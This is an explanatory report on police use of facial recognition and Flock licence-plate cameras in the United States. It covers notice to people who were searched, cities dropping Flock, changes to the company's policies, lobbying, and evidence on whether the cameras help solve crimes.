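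Williams's ignorance was typical. The Washington Post examined records from more than 1,000 American investigations that used facial recognition, and reported in October 2024 that officers often concealed this with phrases such as "through investigative means". In Miami, police made at least 186 arrests after such searches over four years, and only about one in 16 of those arrested was told. The newspaper based that share on public reports and interviews with some of the suspects and their lawyers, so it may have missed some who found out in other ways. Even if the true share were three times as high, more than 80 percent would not have known.

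### Should police tell people after a search?

A duty to notify people of searches would remove much of the circular problem, since they would no longer have to prove a search before learning of it. Washington State already requires agencies to tell criminal defendants before trial if they used facial recognition on them. Such a rule would have helped the suspects in Miami, but not someone the police investigated and ruled out, or a woman whose former husband looked up her car.

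The risk of alerting a suspect is a good reason to delay notice, but rarely a good reason to withhold it permanently. A drug dealer who learns that detectives have been tracking sightings of a car, for example, can change cars and warn the others. American wiretap law has long required notice to the people named in an interception order within 90 days of the order's end, though a judge can postpone it for good cause. German prosecutors can also postpone notice of covert surveillance, but after a year they normally need a court's approval to delay it further. In *Zakharov*, the European court said that people should be told once notice no longer endangers the purpose of the surveillance.

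It is harder to decide whom to notify. A British facial recognition search may compare one picture with 19 million others, and writing to all of those people would be absurd. Notice could go to anyone whom the police investigated because the software suggested them, including those they cleared. For plate readers, the natural recipient is the registered owner of the car. Norfolk's users ran about 230,000 searches in two years, or roughly 315 a day:

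230,000 / 730 ≈ 315

Software could send that many notices, though no clerk could write them by hand. Repeat searches in one investigation would need only one notice.

Notifying a car's owner can also be dangerous. If a woman reports her violent husband and the police look up the couple's car, he would learn of the search from a notice sent to their home. Police also search for missing people, some of whom have fled from the car's registered owner. A notice system would need exceptions for such cases, and someone other than the searching officer would have to approve them. Otherwise, an officer stalking his ex-wife could mark her plate as sensitive and block the letter that might expose him.

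Letting people find out they were looked up would help most where the search log is least informative. In Norfolk, an officer repeatedly entered "protestor identification" as the reason for searches. Nobody in the department asked why, but the people whose cars he looked up would have had good reason to ask if they had known.

A legal duty to notify people does not guarantee that the government will do so. In *Clapper*, the Supreme Court responded to the objection that nobody would ever be able to sue by saying, as the Justice Department had told it, that the government had to notify defendants before using evidence from this surveillance against them. It then emerged that the department's prosecutors had not been telling defendants when evidence was derived from the surveillance. The first notice went out in October 2013, eight months after the court dismissed the case.

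## Has exposure led to systems being stopped or changed?

While the Norfolk drivers wait for their appeal, other American cities have switched off cameras from the same company, Flock, without a court order. Elsewhere officials have changed the rules, kept the cameras as they were, or made the system harder to inspect. Nearly all of these cases concern Flock, so exposing facial recognition may have different results. Essex Police, for example, stopped using its facial recognition vans for about seven months and then resumed.

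### Cameras switched off

Officials in Mountain View, California, found that more than 250 outside agencies had run about 600,000 searches of the city's Flock data without permission. The city shut down all 30 of its cameras in February 2026, according to Freiberger's *Police License Plate Searches Leak Into Public Search Results*. The evidence that exposure caused the shutdown is strong, because the discovery concerned the city's own cameras and the police chief ended their use immediately. Exposure was probably not the only cause, since the ACLU's *Fight Creepy ALPR Cameras* mentions a local coalition that was already campaigning against the cameras.

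In Pflugerville, Texas, it was a resident who found the problem. Petrovich (2026), in *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*, reports that 459 outside agencies had run those searches, and that the city cancelled its $87,500 contract in August. Most of these were probably statewide or nationwide searches for cars elsewhere. The number of agencies is better evidence that something had gone wrong. According to the ACLU, only 83 had authorisation, so at least 376 did not:

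459 − 83 = 376

A city may also act on evidence from elsewhere. Police in Flagstaff, Arizona, had already left Flock's state and national networks, limited sharing to two local agencies and cut retention to 14 days. At a council meeting in December 2025, residents cited EFF's findings about protest searches and the Texas abortion search. The council voted to end the contract for the city's 36 cameras. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) quotes the mayor, Becky Daggett, who had hoped tighter rules would be enough but concluded that residents no longer trusted Flock.

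It is less clear whether exposure led Santa Cruz, California, to end its contract with Flock. The city had learned that its data was in Flock's national network without officials' knowledge, although state law forbids such sharing. But Susie O'Hara, a council member, described a second turning point, when an immigration agent killed Renee Macklin Good in Minneapolis on 7 January 2026. The council voted to end the contract six days later.

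Some agencies in Washington State switched off their Flock license plate cameras to prevent exposure. GeekWire reports that Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley did so before a court ruled on 6 November 2025 that Flock's images were public records, and that Redmond, Lynnwood and Skamania County did so afterward. Skamania's sheriff's office said the ruling endangered the public by opening the data to anyone. The American Immigration Council's *Skamania County, WA Sheriff Disables Flock Safety License Plate Reader Cameras* notes that the county left all six cameras in place, under a contract that runs through December 2026. The state closed the images to the public in March, so the sheriff's stated reason for keeping the cameras off no longer applies.

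Washington cities were responding to immigration enforcement as well as the ruling. Redmond's police acted after ICE arrested seven people, which raised fears that the agency had used the city's data. Lynnwood's council ended its contract in February 2026 over immigration surveillance.

A decision to cancel does not always stop the cameras. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer, Keeps Cameras In Service* (Hughes, 2026) describes police departments that unplugged or removed cameras themselves after Flock ignored requests to take them down. Residents who win a vote may still need to check that the cameras are gone.

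### Is Flock's network shrinking?

The largest count of contracts Flock has lost comes from Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, California. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) gives the group's total at the end of August. The table compares the losses with Flock's claims about its size, which appear in Chatlani's *Worried About Surveillance, States Enact Privacy Laws and Restrict License Plate Readers* (2026), McCreary's *Flock tracks your license plate* (2026), and TechSpot's *Flock is cutting more than a quarter of its workforce* (2026).

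| Date in 2026 | Flock's own figures | Places that had dropped Flock |
|---|---|---|
| January and February | More than 5,000 communities | At least 30 since the start of 2025 |
| August | 6,000 communities | 214 since 2021, 90 of them that month |
| Early December | More than 6,000 communities | More than a dozen since August, from an incomplete count |

The loss figures come from different counts. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and contracts that agencies chose not to renew, and dates them by the vote or announcement. DeFlock's August count was lower, at more than 120 since January 2025, even though it also included places that rejected a contract before signing one. The last row combines the ACLU's list with local news reports. It includes San Diego, whose council voted to end its contract, and Alexandria, Virginia, where the police chief cancelled in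 October, according to *Alexandria cancels Flock contract; license plate cameras go dark Friday* (Belmore, 2026).

Flock's network most likely grew until the summer and has roughly levelled off since. By the company's figures, it gained roughly 1,000 communities between January and August, which would mean that new customers far outnumbered those that left. Rounding could account for much of that gain, since the January figure of "more than 5,000" might have meant 5,800. The company's figure has barely changed since August, and it reported about 20 billion plate reads a month in both January and December. On 2 December it announced that it was cutting 28 percent of its staff, which it attributed to slower growth (DiRienzo, 2026, *Flock lays off 28% of staff, announces anti-abuse camera tech*). The volunteer map can't confirm this trend, because much of its growth came from people mapping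 older cameras.

A city that drops Flock may keep using plate readers from another company. In October, Reno's council approved an eight-year, $21.8 million agreement with Flock's rival Axon that includes replacing the city's Flock cameras (Heath (2026), in *Flock is out in Reno*). Fresno is making the same switch despite residents' objections (Morano (2026), in *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*). Privacy experts told Diaz (2026), in *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*, that the rivals are no better. The rivals' systems could be harder to audit at first, because nobody has spent years learning to read their logs.

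Some places have refused replacement systems too. Albany, California, turned down a smaller Motorola system in September (Aleksey (2026), in *Flock is out*). Tallahassee, Florida, suspended its contracts with Flock and Motorola at the same time.

### New rules on sharing and storage

The best evidence that exposure changed Flock's rules concerns federal access. Langley, Flock's chief executive, had denied that the company had federal contracts. In August 2025, the company admitted the Border Patrol pilot to 9News, a Denver television station. When Langley corrected the record, he also disclosed a second pilot, with Homeland Security Investigations, and said that federal agencies would lose access to state and nationwide searches. Since he announced the new rule in the same statement as the correction, the two were very likely related.

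That October, Flock announced filters to block searches that mention civil immigration or reproductive healthcare where state law forbids such searches. The evidence that the filters work is weaker than the evidence of what prompted them. O'Hara worried that an officer could choose a more "palatable" reason from the menu, and Cleveland's log showed immigration searches even after the city turned on its filter.

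A legal settlement can be harder to undo than a vendor's setting. In October 2021, ACLU affiliates and EFF sued the sheriff of Marin County, California, for sharing drivers' data with immigration and out-of-state agencies. In May 2022, the sheriff agreed to stop sharing the data outside California, in a settlement that also binds future sheriffs.

On 13 August 2026, Flock announced that it would cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven and require checks for misuse. The announcement followed dozens of cases of police abuse (Constantin, 2026, *Flock Safety privacy changes*). The timing makes exposure a likely cause, especially as customers were leaving faster that month than ever before. But police can still choose 30 days or longer (Tsui, 2026, *Flock Cameras Will Now Keep Your Car's Photos For 7 Days*).

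Where police accept the default, an officer will be able to search far less of a driver's past. Flock's cameras around Norfolk recorded Schmidt about 3.9 times a day:

3.9 × 30 = 117 sightings

3.9 × 7 ≈ 27 sightings

The shorter period still covers a full working week, so the data could reveal where someone works or worships. It also leaves drivers only a week to obtain their own data, and the Boulder commuter waited that long for a first reply.

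### When exposure leads to more secrecy

After Washington's cities lost in court over the images, Flock told The Seattle Times that it was seeking a "legislative fix" to the state's records law, and the legislature soon passed one. The ruling almost certainly prompted the change, but Flock's influence is less certain because cities and police had their own reasons to want it.

Flock's removal of names and license plates from network logs in December 2025 fits the same pattern, since released logs had exposed police investigations as well as misconduct. In both cases the privacy problem was real, but it could have been solved with less secrecy.

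### Lobbying and new laws

McCreary's figures come from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics. They cover January 2025 to the summer of 2026:

| Where Flock lobbied | Spending | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | $1.27 million | Homeland security, policing and crime |
| California | $180,000 | Bills to limit storage and sharing and to require audits |
| Massachusetts | $169,000 | Police and fire services |
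| Wisconsin | $102,000 | Grants to help police buy plate readers |

Flock spent at least $1 million on state lobbying. The true figure is almost certainly higher, because 18 of the 34 states where its lobbyists were active published no totals. Axon has spent much more on federal lobbying, nearly $5.3 million since 2024, but that covers everything it sells.

In California, five of the six bills Flock lobbied on died or stalled, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the sixth in 2025. It is hard to tell how much Flock's spending contributed, because the police might well have persuaded Newsom without its help. Sabalow (2026), in *'Don't Flock me'*, counts at least 39 police agencies and officers' unions against a similar bill this year, and they have spent at least $5.6 million on legislative campaigns since 2000. Newsom said he vetoed the 2025 bill because deleting data within 60 days could hinder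 cold cases and searches for missing people, and because the budget had no money for the audits.

Opposition to the cameras now comes from both parties. Arkansas, Idaho and Montana, all conservative states, passed laws in 2025 to protect data that includes plate scans. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas moved to stop state agencies from funding Flock cameras and halted new ones along state roads. President Trump has spoken in favour of the cameras.

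At a Senate subcommittee hearing on plate readers in September 2026, the ACLU called for a ban. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, had already promised a bill to withhold federal money from police departments that use plate readers. In mid-November, Truth Tony (2026) wrote in the newsletter *Flock Cameras Shook the 2026 Midterms* that Texas lawmakers were moving towards a ban and that California was still failing to pass basic rules. This is weak evidence that Texas will pass a ban, since many bills that lawmakers announce never pass.

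### Do the cameras solve crimes?

Police have good examples of plate readers helping to solve crimes. In May 2026 someone shot and killed a woman in Tustin, California, shortly after she had testified against her ex-husband in a restraining order case. The police chief, Sean Thuilliez, told Sabalow that plate readers helped detectives rule out the ex-husband and catch a former boyfriend at the Mexican border within a weekend. The former boyfriend now faces a murder charge. Because the arrest came so quickly, a seven-day limit probably would not have prevented it.

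Examples like this show that plate readers can solve crimes, but not how often they solve crimes that detectives would not have solved otherwise. Berkeley's police told their council that after the city installed 52 Flock cameras in 2025, officers used the readers in 121 cases, which contributed to 58 arrests and the recovery of 37 stolen vehicles. They also reported that the share of robberies they solved rose from 34 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2025.

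The cameras may have caused part of this large rise, but the figures cover one city over two years, with no similar city for comparison. The police might have solved more robberies because there were fewer to investigate, or because they assigned more detectives. The figures also don't show whether the cameras prevented any robberies.

The cancellations make a better test possible. Researchers could compare how many robberies police solved before and after August 2026 in cities that switched off their cameras that month and in similar cities that kept theirs. If plate readers account for much of Berkeley's improvement, police in the cities without them should solve noticeably fewer robberies.

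### What successful campaigns had in common

Many successful campaigns had evidence about the city's own cameras, an elected council with power over the contract, and a renewal date. Columbus, Ohio, had all three. After a year of misuse allegations, its council president announced that the city would let its contract expire on 25 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026). A renewal date helps because opponents only have to stop the council from approving more money, instead of winning a vote to cancel the contract.

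But campaigns have won without one or more of these. The ACLU lists 57 decisions against Flock in the states from Arizona to Texas, and describes only nine as refusals to renew. A police department or city manager, not an elected body, made at least eight of the decisions. Flagstaff acted largely on evidence from other places.

In Denver, all three were present and the cameras still stayed. The city council voted unanimously in the spring of 2025 to end the contract, and that summer the search log revealed the searches on ICE's behalf. In October, Mayor Mike Johnston extended the contract anyway, arguing that the cameras were useful against crime, Chatlani reports. The council had power over the contract but not the final say. In nearby Fort Collins, where the council did decide, it voted 6–1 in June 2026 to cancel (Baker (2026), in *Fort Collins drops Flock surveillance, directs data collection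 to stop*).

Similarly, Los Angeles council members voted 9–6 in October 2026 to veto a police pilot of Axon's plate readers, but they needed ten votes, so the pilot went ahead (Rainey, 2026, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*). Campaigners should find out early who can sign or extend a contract and how many votes it takes to block it.

Even a council with the final say may decide to keep the cameras. Cleveland's council gave Flock a six-month extension despite growing opposition, and it is due to vote on 7 December on an agreement with Axon that includes new safeguards, according to *Cleveland nears deal for new license plate cameras with guardrails* (Lewis, 2026). In Athens County, Ohio, the ACLU helped organise a public meeting about the cameras, which several elected officials attended, but the county renewed its contract. Such failures are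 probably more common than they seem, because campaign groups mostly list their victories.

Voters in two places have rejected surveillance cameras. On 3 November 2026, residents of League City, Texas, voted against keeping their 55 cameras by 25,436 to 21,673 in the unofficial count. The vote was advisory, but the council had promised to remove or cover the cameras within 72 hours of certifying a "no" result (Percival, 2026, *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras*). Voters in York, Maine, ordered the town to remove its plate readers and required a public vote before it installs any new surveillance technology, so officials there can't simply change supplier as Reno's did.
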